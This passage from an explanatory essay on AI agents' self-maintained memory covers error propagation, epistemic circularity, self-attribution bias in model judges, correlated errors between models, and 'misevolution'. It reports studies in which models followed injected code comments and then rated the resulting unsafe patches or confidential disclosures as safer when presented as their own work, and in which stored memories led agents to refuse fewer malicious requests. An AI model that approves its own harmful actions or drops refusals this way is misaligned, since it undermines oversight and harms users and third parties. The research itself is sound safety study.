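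| Memory | All nine settings | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the ReAct agent) | 40.6% | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Stored abstractions | 49.0% | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| Trajectories and abstractions | 49.3% | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% |
| Anti-Persistence | 59.9% | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% |

Stored abstractions still raised success above that of the no-memory agent in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by about eight points on average. The paper's title, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, therefore overstates this part of the result. Reflexion, an older method in which the agent stores written reflections on its attempts, averaged 52.9%, almost the same as trajectories alone. Ten rounds may be too few to show the later decline that Zhang and colleagues measured and that *Hippo* (2026) also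 reports for its comparison systems.

The effect of keeping abstractions also varied with the model. Adding them to the trajectories lowered Llama-4-Scout's average by about ten points and raised Gemma's by about two. Gemma was the strongest of the three models when run without memory. A more capable model may be better at ignoring a poor rule, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in several ways, including how it selects and writes guidance, so a narrower comparison is more informative. Wang and colleagues had agents write guidance for each task in the same way, then either discarded it or stored it for later tasks.

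| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 points |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 points |

Discarding the guidance was better all four times, though keeping it pushed only Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld below its no-memory score, by less than three points. The comparison shows that stored guidance did harm in these settings but not how, because guidance written for one task can mislead the agent in another without producing a new false rule.

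### How strong the evidence for reproduction is

The direct evidence comes from the paper's appendix, where Wang and colleagues traced the origins of stored abstractions. They flagged an abstraction if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on test tasks where it retrieved the abstraction than on those where it did not. They counted an abstraction as the parent of a new one if it was in context during a task from which the agent inferred the new one. In most of the six settings, abstractions with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

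Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but so could task difficulty. A sound rule about a hard kind of task will look harmful because the agent often fails such tasks anyway. Other rules that the agent infers from the same tasks will also tend to be flagged, even if no error passed from one rule to another. The audit does not adjust for difficulty. It also gives no group sizes, so a large gap could rest on a handful of rules. Wang and colleagues describe the result only as an association.

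Two smaller experiments in the appendix suggest that much of the harm may come from direct use of skills. In one, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in simulated applications and succeeded on 23% without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately false ones, which is about one task fewer than without skills. In the other, GPT-5.5 screened new skills before the agent could store them, which raised success on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence as a fixed layer, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The layer never changed, so the loss could not have come from new false skills accumulating in it. Neither experiment has error estimates.

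### When an error spreads and when it dies out

Wang and colleagues use three probabilities to describe how an error returns. An agent draws on records with a flagged parent with probability q, produces a flagged abstraction from them with probability α, and admits it to memory with probability η. The probability of all three in one round of synthesis is q × α × η, so the error cannot return by this route if any of the three is zero. The product doesn't show whether errors multiply over time, because one false rule can guide many tasks.

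A simple branching model, of the kind biologists use for populations, can illustrate that further step. Its numbers are invented, and Wang and colleagues do not propose it. Let a false rule guide T tasks, let a share s of those tasks yield a new rule with the same error, and let the check admit a share a of the new rules. The average number of successors is

R = T × s × a

With T = 10, s = 0.2 and a = 0.8, R is 1.6. Each false rule leaves an average of 1.6 successors, and the fifth generation averages about ten rules, even though the check rejects 20% of faulty candidates. If the check admits only 40% of them, R is 0.8 and the fifth generation averages a third of a rule. The error then tends to die out, after an average of five false rules including the original. The turning point is R = 1, which this agent reaches when its check admits half of the faulty candidates, so a check can miss many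 errors and still contain them. Even at R = 1.6, a line of errors has a probability of about 0.31 of dying out by chance if the ten tasks are independent.

T depends on when the owner deletes a false rule. Deleting it after it has guided all ten tasks does not reduce its expected successors, because the agent can still infer them from existing trajectories. If the owner instead deletes each false rule after five tasks, R falls from 1.6 to 0.8, the same improvement as the stricter check.

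In a real agent, false lessons would spread faster or slower than in the model. The agent might infer several rules from one trajectory, which raises R, or merge duplicate rules and run out of new tasks to apply them to, which slows growth. It can also make the original mistake again. The shop's star ratings still reward refunds, so the agent could relearn the refund lesson even after every descendant is gone.

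When the check is poor, stricter deletion also removes useful entries. Xiong and colleagues let their agents delete records that had led to bad results. This raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with the coarse one. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) reaches a related result in a mathematical model of a memory with limited space. The long-run share of good entries depends on how often the agent fails and on how often its verifier flags good entries relative to bad ones. The paper's remedy is to delete an entry only after several failures, which makes wrongful deletions much rarer. In the branching model, that delay also lets a false rule guide more tasks before it is deleted.

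## Why a check that relies on the same beliefs adds little evidence

In the branching model above, whether false rules die out depends partly on how many of them the agent's check admits. A check by the same agent is likely to admit many, because it has the same problem as any source of information tested against itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this problem to asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar would both say yes.

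### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The standard modern example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who published it in 2000. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works perfectly, but she has no reason to believe either that it works or that it doesn't. She reads it often and believes what it shows. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets out her reasoning in steps that amount to the following:

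(a) This time, the gauge reads "full".
(b) The tank is full.
(c) So the reading matches the tank's contents this time.
(d) The reading has matched the contents every time so far.
(e) So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne knows (a) by looking and gets (b) from the gauge. Step (c) follows from the two together, (d) collects many results like (c), and (e) generalises from a long record, as people often do. All five statements are true, but Roxanne has learned nothing about whether the gauge is accurate, because she never compared it with anything else, such as a dipstick in the tank. She reached (b) by trusting the reading in (a), so the two were certain to match. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after someone trying to lift herself by her own bootstraps.

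Roxanne can justify (b) only by assuming that the gauge is reliable. The philosopher William Alston called this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary logical circularity because the conclusion isn't one of the premises.

Real drivers are rarely in Roxanne's position. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, points out that a working fuel gauge falls as the car is driven and returns to full after refuelling. A driver who notices this has an independent check on the gauge, perhaps without thinking of it as one.

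### From a gauge to a stored memory

Suppose the shop agent's memory contains the line "the kettle supplier delivers on Tuesdays", and the owner asks the agent to audit its memory. The agent reads the line, believes it, and marks it as correct. After 200 lines, it reports that its memory is accurate. An agent would seldom reason this crudely, but an audit comes close when the software puts the whole memory in the context window and gives the model no other information about the shop. The model's beliefs about the supplier then come from the line under review, or from other lines that the agent derived from it.

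Rules of conduct can produce the same pattern. If the agent uses the refund lesson to judge a new transcript and then records a success for that lesson, its judgement replaces step (b).

Alston argued that nobody can show that a basic source of belief, such as perception, introspection, memory or reasoning, is reliable without relying on that source at some point. For example, someone who wants to test her eyesight against a sample of past observations has to find out which observations were right, and the obvious way is to look again. In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, Steup (2013) likewise argues that any defence of the reliability of human memory has to use memory.

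An agent's stored memory is a set of text files, so it is more like Roxanne's gauge than a basic source. The agent can get outside evidence about many of its entries. For example, it can compare the line about the supplier with delivery notes, if it has access to them. Alston's claim applies better to the model's judgement, because the agent has to interpret those notes with the same weights that produced the entry. To test its judgement, the agent needs answers that someone else has established.

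### Disputes about circular support

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and her inferences are all reliable, so the theory seems to imply that her conclusion is justified. Vogel took this as a reason to reject reliabilism. In 2002, the philosopher Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem affects any theory that lets people learn from a source before they know it is reliable, because such a theory makes knowledge of reliability too easy.

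Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes a man who tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. When a card looks red, he concludes that it is red and that his vision therefore worked. He could have known before the first card that every trial would end this way, so the results can't confirm that his vision is reliable. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls such a test a "no-lose investigation" and argues that an inquiry that cannot undermine a claim cannot support it either. In his example, a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man orders him to recount his conquests truthfully if he has any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The king will hear much the same stories either way, so he learns nothing from them. An owner who asks a model to write the best case for a stored lesson is in a similar position,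 since the model can probably write one for a false lesson too.

Reliabilists have two main replies. Alston accepted that a circular argument can justify its conclusion if the source is in fact reliable, and in Alston (1986), *Epistemic Circularity*, he described his overall results as mixed but mostly optimistic. He later conceded that such an argument offers "a stone instead of bread", because a believer in crystal balls could also say that their argument works if crystal balls are reliable. Briesen argues instead that Roxanne's bootstrapping doesn't justify its conclusion under reliabilism, because bootstrapping is not a reliable process. People can apply it to bad sources as easily as to good ones, so it often leads to false conclusions.

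Another view is that circularity is harmless as long as nobody has reason to doubt the source. The philosopher Michael Bergmann argued that someone who does doubt a source cannot remove the doubt with beliefs that come from it. Steup considers it foolish to confirm a crystal ball with its own predictions, and dogmatic to trust a witness only because the witness claims to be reliable. But he thinks a listener can properly judge a witness by critically examining a rich body of the witness's testimony. The main argument for tolerating some circularity is that the alternative may be scepticism. If people had to establish that a source is reliable before learning anything from it, they would need a second source to do so, and a third to vouch for the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no solution is completely satisfactory. Roxanne, for example, does not doubt her gauge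 and merely knows nothing about it, yet her conclusion still seems unearned.

Alston's position is strongest when an agent's memory consists mostly of facts copied from its owner's messages. Such a memory may well be reliable, and the agent may then have good grounds for its beliefs without auditing anything. But an owner who orders an audit wants to know whether the memory is reliable, and Alston's argument only shows what follows if it is. The appeal to an absence of doubt is weak for any agent that repeatedly rewrites its lessons, because the measured declines described earlier are a reason for doubt. The threat of scepticism also has less force here, because the shop can consult its accounts, whereas a person cannot do without perception and memory altogether. Vogel's and Cohen's objection therefore seems right for an agent that reviews its memory using only that memory.

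Philosophers also disagree about which of Roxanne's steps is at fault. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) defends a qualified version of the view that she goes wrong at (b), because she has no right to trust a source of unknown reliability on any subject. Vogel later located the fault in the final inference, and proposed that nobody may use a rule to establish its own reliability. Cohen finds it hard to see why Roxanne could know that her gauge has made no errors but not that it is reliable. Applied strictly, Barnett's view would stop an agent from acting on any entry whose source it has no reason to trust. A more practical policy for a shop is to let the agent act on unconfirmed entries in low-stakes work, but never count its agreement with them as evidence that they are true.

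### How much a passed check is worth

Probability theory gives a way to measure how much a check adds. If an entry has some initial probability of being true, then after it passes a check,

odds after = odds before × L,  L = P(pass if true) / P(pass if false)

The odds are the probability that the entry is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio, L, is the probability that the check passes a true entry divided by the probability that it passes a false one. In Roxanne's procedure, the gauge passes every time whether or not it works, so L is 1 and the odds stay the same.

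Suppose an entry has an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of 4 to 1. A strict check passes 90% of true entries and 20% of false ones, so L, the ratio of those two rates, is 4.5. If the entry passes, the odds rise to 18 to 1, or about 95%. A lenient check passes 95% of true entries and 85% of false ones, so L is about 1.12 and a pass raises the probability to about 82%. These rates are invented. The next section covers experiments on how leniently models judge their own work.

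| Checks the entry has passed | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One lenient check | 82% |
| One strict check | 95% |
| The strict check twice, with the second verdict always copying the first | 95% |
| Two strict checks, with the second copying the first half the time | 97% |
| Two independent strict checks | 99% |

Two checks are independent if, once we know whether the entry is true, the result of one doesn't change the probability of the other's result. A fully correlated second check always gives the same verdict as the first, so passing it adds no evidence, however many times the agent repeats it. Even independent checks each add little if they are lenient. An entry would have to pass 14 independent lenient checks to gain as much support as it gets from one strict check.

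There is a further reason to expect an agent to approve a high share of the false entries it proposes. The agent wrote "refunds please customers" because its beliefs and its reading of the records favoured that lesson. Reviewing the entry with the same beliefs and records largely repeats a check that the entry has, in effect, already passed. A model might therefore reject most false entries written by others and still approve most of its own. Testing the reviewer on random false statements would not reveal this.

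Repeating a check helps against random error. In an example from Barnett, a traveller called Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" Knights and knaves will both say yes, while a fool has an even chance of saying yes. If Raymond starts by considering the three types equally likely (an assumption added here), one yes raises the probability that the stranger is a knight from 33% to 40%, and a second yes to the same question raises it to 44%. Further answers cannot raise it above 50%, because they gradually rule out fools but don't separate knights from knaves. A model that sometimes misreads a transcript is like the fool, and running the review several times may expose the error. A model that consistently treats customer satisfaction as success is more like the knave,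 and every run will probably repeat the mistake.

Reading a source and believing what it says is no reason to trust it more, even if it deserves trust. Cohen discusses Jonathan Weisberg's example of Starla, who knows that a newspaper is reliable, reads one sentence and believes it, then becomes slightly more confident in the next. Even this small increase isn't justified, because she expected the first sentence to be true before she read it. Likewise, an agent that knows 80% of its memory entries are true should not raise that figure after reading ten of them and finding them believable.

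The number of entries that pass can also be misleading. If 80 of 100 candidate entries are true, the strict check accepts 72 true and 4 false entries, while the lenient check accepts 76 true and 17 false ones. An owner who sees only the approval rates, 76% and 93%, might think that the agent with the lenient check has the better memory. To find out how many false entries a check passes, someone has to test it on entries whose truth they have established by other means. If the agent itself decides which entries are false, it has the same problem as Roxanne.

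A lenient check's rejections are more informative than its approvals. The lenient check above rejects only 7 of the 100 candidates, 4 true and 3 false, so a rejected entry has a 57% chance of being true, down from 80% before the check. A rejection is therefore a good reason to look at the entry again, but automatically deleting rejected entries would remove more true entries than false ones. Requiring two independent strict checks would reject nearly all the false candidates, but also about 15 of the 80 true ones.

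If the other numbers in the earlier branching model stay the same, R is 1.7 with the lenient check, so false rules would tend to multiply. With the strict check, R is 0.4, so they would tend to die out.

### What an agent can usefully check itself

An agent can often catch arithmetic slips by repeating the calculation. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its sums wrong through random slips, and each slip is equally likely to produce any of ten wrong totals. If two separate attempts give the same total, the chance that it is wrong is about 1 in 3,600. But if the agent used last year's price list both times, the two totals will agree and both will be wrong. The agent should also make the second attempt without seeing the first answer, because it may otherwise repeat that answer.

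An agent can also usefully check its memory for contradictions. The shop agent's memory contains both a rule to give refunds only within thirty days and a later lesson to offer the refund before the customer asks. The agent may have written the two in different sessions and never compared them. If it reads them side by side, it can see that they conflict when a customer complains after thirty days, without knowing anything more about the shop. It still needs the written policy to decide which one to change.

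Self-checking also works for problems where a solution is harder to find than to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some effort, but checking 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. A model that struggles to plan a week of deliveries may still be able to confirm that no driver is in two places at once. The check uses a different, simpler procedure than the search, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake. But it covers only the conditions the agent has written down, so an unworkable plan will pass if nobody recorded that a driver is on holiday.

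These differences may help explain why the coarse check that Xiong and colleagues tested helped their medical agent but not their driving agent. An agent may notice that it has not finished a query even if it could not recognise a wrong answer, whereas a driving path can look complete and still be poor. Xiong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Consistent entries can all be false

A set of entries is consistent if they could all be true together, but this doesn't mean that any of them is true. Suppose the shop's kettles have a one-year guarantee, and the agent misreads the manufacturer's page as offering two years. Over the next few months it stores these entries:

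- The guarantee on the kettle lasts two years.
- Kettles sold in March 2025 are covered until March 2027.
- Mr Lind bought his kettle in March 2025, so his repair in June 2026 is free.
- The manufacturer will pay the shop for Mr Lind's repair.

The dates agree, and each later entry follows from earlier ones and the terms of the guarantee. A reviewer who looked only for contradictions would approve all four entries, but would also approve a version with a one-year guarantee, cover until March 2026 and a repair that Mr Lind has to pay for. Both versions are internally consistent, so the agent needs the manufacturer's page or other evidence to choose between them.

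Some philosophers hold that beliefs become knowledge when a whole system of them fits together well enough. James Van Cleve objected that this view makes it no harder for Roxanne to conclude that her gauge is reliable, since that belief fits very well with her other beliefs about the tank. Random errors are easier to detect through inconsistency than systematic ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvin Goldman's suggestion that a person with randomly unreliable eyesight would notice a mass of conflicting beliefs. Cohen points out that a systematic fault, such as red things always looking green, need not produce any conflict. Someone who forges a memory can also make its entries agree, which is why formal results on counterfeit memories matter for detecting deliberate changes.

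Contrary evidence may not be enough to correct a mistake that several memory entries agree on. If the manufacturer refuses to pay for Mr Lind's repair, the agent has a record that conflicts with the fourth entry. It could reread the guarantee and correct all four entries. It could also add "the manufacturer rejected the claim by mistake", which would make the memory consistent again but leave the original error in place. This may look more reasonable, because four entries support the claim and only one record counts against it. But the four entries all depend on one misreading, so the agent should count them as one piece of evidence. It can do that only if it recorded where each entry came from.

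## How models judge work they have just done themselves

A self-check is less useful the more of its own mistakes a model approves. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that how many it approves can depend on where the work appears in a conversation. Models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own earlier output than when the identical action appears in a new conversation, a tendency the researchers call self-attribution bias.

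### The same work in three places

Khullar and colleagues compared three ways of asking a language model to rate a piece of work. In the baseline, they put the work in the user's message in a fresh context. In the previous-turn format, the user asked the model to rate the work in its last reply. In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it within one reply.

The main experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. A model wrote a patch, a small change to the code, and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

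The researchers scored these ratings by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores 0.5. These are the results for GPT-5 and its own patches:

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
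|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings more for faulty patches than for working ones. Raising them all by the same amount would not have changed it. An AUROC of 0.89 is still far better than guessing, so reviewing in the same turn weakened the check but did not make it useless.

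In a security test, the researchers planted comments in the code that encouraged unsafe methods, a technique called prompt injection, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the model approved unsafe patches, since the rate could have risen from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

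In a simulated company's email system, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. In an earlier study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models that had been made to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

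Khullar and colleagues report ten models but list eleven, all from 2024 and 2025. The effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Why fixed examples give a better result

An evaluation is on-policy when a model rates work it has just generated. It is off-policy when the model rates fixed examples from another model or a person, even if the software inserts them into the conversation as the model's own reply. Developers often test reviewing models off-policy because they can reuse one set of examples for every model, but an agent's review of its own work is always on-policy.

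In the patch test, the off-policy AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributed formats, so a developer who used only fixed examples would have missed the problem. However, this comparison is flawed because the judge changed as well as the relation between judge and author. GPT-5 rated its own code for the on-policy figures, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for the off-policy figures. A grid in which the models rated their own and one another's patches provides better evidence. Ratings rose most when the judge and the author were the same model. If the previous-turn format simply made every judge more generous, ratings would have risen by similar amounts throughout the grid.

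The bias sometimes appeared even with fixed examples. The computer-use scenarios, which included scam emails and fake virus warnings, were entirely off-policy, and ratings still shifted.

Telling a model who wrote the work had little effect on its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues kept an unsafe patch in the user's message and changed only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Removing the words "your patch" from a review prompt would therefore do little good if the patch is still in the model's previous turn. As a simple remedy, they suggest moving the patch to a fresh context.

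Allowing more hidden reasoning did not consistently help either, at least for Claude Sonnet 4 on code security. The cause of the bias is still unclear. In the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, a reader asked how much of the bias comes from having the work in the context twice, and how much from the steps that led to it. The experiments do not separate the two.

### From patches to stored lessons

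Khullar and colleagues did not test changes to memory, so applying their results to memory is an inference. The closest match to their tests is an agent that writes a lesson and approves it in the same turn, as OpenClaw does by default with learned skills. OpenClaw's nightly consolidation runs in a fresh context and is closer to the baseline. If the bias carries over, the shop agent would be more likely to accept "refunds please customers" at the end of the kettle conversation than in a new conversation the next morning.

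Suppose a check admits 10% of false lessons in a fresh context and 50% in the same turn. With the other invented numbers in the earlier branching model unchanged, this fivefold difference raises R from 0.2 to 1, the point at which false rules no longer tend to die out.

The difference in practice is hard to predict. Software tests can show whether a patch works, but there is no such test for a lesson about customers, so even a review in a fresh context will probably be much less accurate than GPT-5's was. Agents also work through many turns and often summarize older ones, and the study covered neither. A stored entry usually appears alongside the model's instructions rather than as the model's own reply, so a later audit of old entries may avoid this bias.

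### Does a model prefer its own work?

Researchers have described two related effects, which differ from self-attribution bias in what the experiments vary and measure.

| Effect | What varies | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | Whether the work appears as the model's own turn | Ratings of the same work |
| Self-preference | Who actually wrote the work | Ratings of work of similar quality |
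| Self-correction blind spot | Whether an error appears in the model's own turn | How often the model corrects the same error |

Self-preference was the first of these to attract wide attention. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for that text, according to Khullar and colleagues.

Uncertainty has since turned out to explain much of the measured self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model is often a poor judge of questions it can't answer, so it may pick its own wrong answer because it is uncertain. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose that one. When they reproduced four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average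 of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half the results remained statistically significant. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the bias that remained after this correction was close to zero for a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights but 11.9 percentage points for one with 32 billion.

Objective criteria do not reliably remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models whether pieces of code met particular requirements, and compared their verdicts with test results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in unrelated models' code. The ratio is probably so large partly because GPT-5 rarely missed other models' failures. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for several other judges.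 On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant bias.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200. The models then rated the selections, including their own, without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average ratings. This preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, giving at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion as one of two neighbouring scores.

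The ten judges then rated the same selections with a label for who had made them. The selections averaged about 4.9 on a seven-point scale when labelled "your own selection" and about 4.5 when attributed to another language model, regardless of who had actually made them. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label.

Authorship labels on story ideas moved ratings by about 7% of the scale's range. This is fairly close to what Khullar and colleagues found for unsafe code, where stated authorship hardly mattered and the differences were typically within 5%. Story ideas also leave more room for taste, which may explain the larger effect. Labelling an entry as coming from "the agent" may therefore have a small effect on a reviewing model's verdict, especially if the entry is a matter of judgement.

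### Errors that go uncorrected

The self-correction blind spot is a model's failure to correct an error in its own reply when it would correct the same error in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by inserting identical errors in both places. One example was the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. The size of the blind spot is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

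A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

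The models could correct the errors in a user's message, so they had the necessary knowledge. Tsui traces the gap to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Nobody had asked the models to review their replies, so the result mainly concerns whether a model starts to correct itself unprompted. An agent that writes notes while it works also has no prompt to review them, but an agent whose software asks it to check a note does.

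Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same models were given these errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh context may therefore help much less with a model's real mistakes than the results with inserted errors suggest. Some of those mistakes will come from knowledge the model lacks, which a fresh context doesn't supply.

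*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh contexts on longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. It found 27.1% of the errors in a new session that contained only the work, and 28.3% in a single review in the original session. The fresh review raised fewer false alarms, but its overall score was not significantly better. It clearly beat a second review in the original session, which found 22.7% of the errors and raised more false alarms.

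This is weak evidence about the best place for a review. Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified, and the records of the other runs do not include the model's original output. The errors were also planted rather than made by the model, and self-attribution bias is usually weaker with such errors, so the test may understate how much a fresh session helps an agent review its own mistakes.

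### Where self-review works

GPT-5 ranked its own patches almost perfectly in a fresh context, so a model can sometimes judge its own work well. *Self-Attribution Bias* also reports that judges in fresh contexts showed little leniency towards their own patches. But one reader questioned how informative the ratings were, because most of the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the smaller GPT-5-nano. A judge may rank one model's patches well but still compare different models poorly.

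The benefit of checking answers also depends on the kind of task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy improves if a model keeps generating answers until a judge accepts one. For example, if 60% of a model's answers are correct and 75% of those the judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where a judge can often check each step.

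Across all the tasks, though, models gained little from checking their own answers. One likely reason is that newer models already check themselves as they work, which leaves less for the same model to find in a further check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

A model can get much better evidence about its work by running a test. In an example from *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), GLM-5.2 has to complete a proof that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. It plans to run the finished proof through a compiler for Coq, a language for formal proofs. The compiler rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is, so it is an outside check even though the agent runs it.

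### How independent is a second model?

Another model has no earlier turn of its own that could bias its judgment. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, judges from a different model family brought the largest gains, and the gains shrank as the judge's answers became more similar to those of the model it was judging.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A judge that would give the same wrong answer as the model it reviews will mark that answer as correct.

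*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation was probably unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

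n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With φ = 0.391, the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same measure across three sets of questions. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member, and on the other two sets the best member beat the panel.

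Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the models were also worth only about two votes on a separate test of judging which of two responses was better.

In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote among models from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The vote helped mainly because the panel included accurate judges.

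Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because their errors are correlated. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. If memory reviews were equally correlated, three models approving the memory entry "refunds please customers" would count as about 1.7 independent votes.

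## What happens to ethical judgement when the agent is its own judge

A shop's star ratings support the factual claim that refunds please customers. The shop's AI agent goes wrong when it treats this claim as a reason to give refunds, because that is a judgement about what it ought to do. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how such judgements change as an agent builds up a memory. They call it misevolution when an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended or harmful behaviour.

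### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as writing a computer virus. Shao and colleagues tested whether ordinary work could make a model less likely to refuse without changing its weights. They ran a coding agent called SE-Agent on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and stored the strategies it drew from its attempts. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code.

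| Result | No stored strategies | Stored strategies | Stored strategies and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

With the strategies in context, about a quarter of the responses counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks. Warning the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently reversed just over a quarter of the fall in refusals.

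The strategies came from harmless work and raised the agent's success rate on 50 software problems from 46% to 60%. An owner who judged the memory by that score would have kept it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 21 combinations of agent and learning method. Learned skills improved ordinary performance in 15 of them and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A successful attempt can contain both a useful procedure and an unsafe step, and the agent may save them as one skill. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns against treating evidence of capability as evidence of safety.

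In Shao and colleagues' comparison, the prompt with strategies was much longer than the one without them, and it also encouraged the agent to use past successes to complete the current task. Some of the change could therefore come from the prompt's length or wording. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to agents that had learned only from harmless web tasks. To control for length, they included a third condition that replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length.

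| Share of harmful web requests carried out | No memory | Stored experience | Extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
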